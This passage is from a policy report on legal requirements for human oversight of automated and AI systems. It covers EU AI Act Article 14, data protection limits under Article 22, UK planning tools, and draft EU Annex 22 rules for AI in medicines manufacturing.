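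Article 14 mainly gives people the means to oversee a system. It sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and a provider could supply clear explanations and a stop button to a reviewer who approves everything. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful. The requirement for separate confirmation by two people is stronger because it prescribes an action, but it will work only if the second person doesn't simply follow the first.

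Robodebt itself would probably fall outside the Act, which regulates AI systems rather than fixed arithmetic.

### Data work outside these rules

Most of the data processing in the earlier cases doesn't involve decisions about individuals. A depth profile of a tungsten oxide film isn't about a person. Injury records are, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them to count injuries, not to decide anyone's compensation. A list of themes from a consultation may affect millions of people through a change of policy, but it isn't a decision about any one of them. Such processing usually doesn't meet the first condition of the data protection tests, that there is a decision about an individual, so an organisation can comply fully with the tests and still have nobody checking its results.

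The legal test of human involvement applies to one of the UK planning tools, PlanAssist, but not to another, Extract. PlanAssist recommends whether to approve a homeowner's application, and the ICO counts the approval or refusal of a permit as a legal effect, so whether a qualified officer reads the report properly is a legal question as well as a practical one. Extract only produces map data. A misplaced boundary can mislead a homeowner, but it is not a decision about that person. A court could try to extend the reasoning of SCHUFA to such data, but the analogy would be weak because SCHUFA concerned a credit score, which evaluates a person rather than land.

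*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review from LOTI, London's local government innovation body, points out that wider data protection law and public sector rules can require review and transparency even where Article 22 doesn't apply. These duties depend on whether an organisation is in the public sector or uses personal data, so many laboratories and mapping services would not come under them.

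Draft EU rules on medicines manufacturing show how regulation could cover the data processing itself. The European Commission published them in July 2025 as Annex 22, an addition to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. They cover AI models whose output directly affects patient safety, the quality of a medicine or the integrity of records, whether or not anyone makes a decision about an individual. For these critical uses, the draft permits only models that no longer learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out generative AI. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the manufacturer should consider letting it return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

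The draft also links the amount of human review to the amount of testing. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision, it must keep records of that person's work and may have to review every output. For example, a company using a model to find cracks in glass vials could test the model extensively beforehand, or test it less and have someone inspect every vial.
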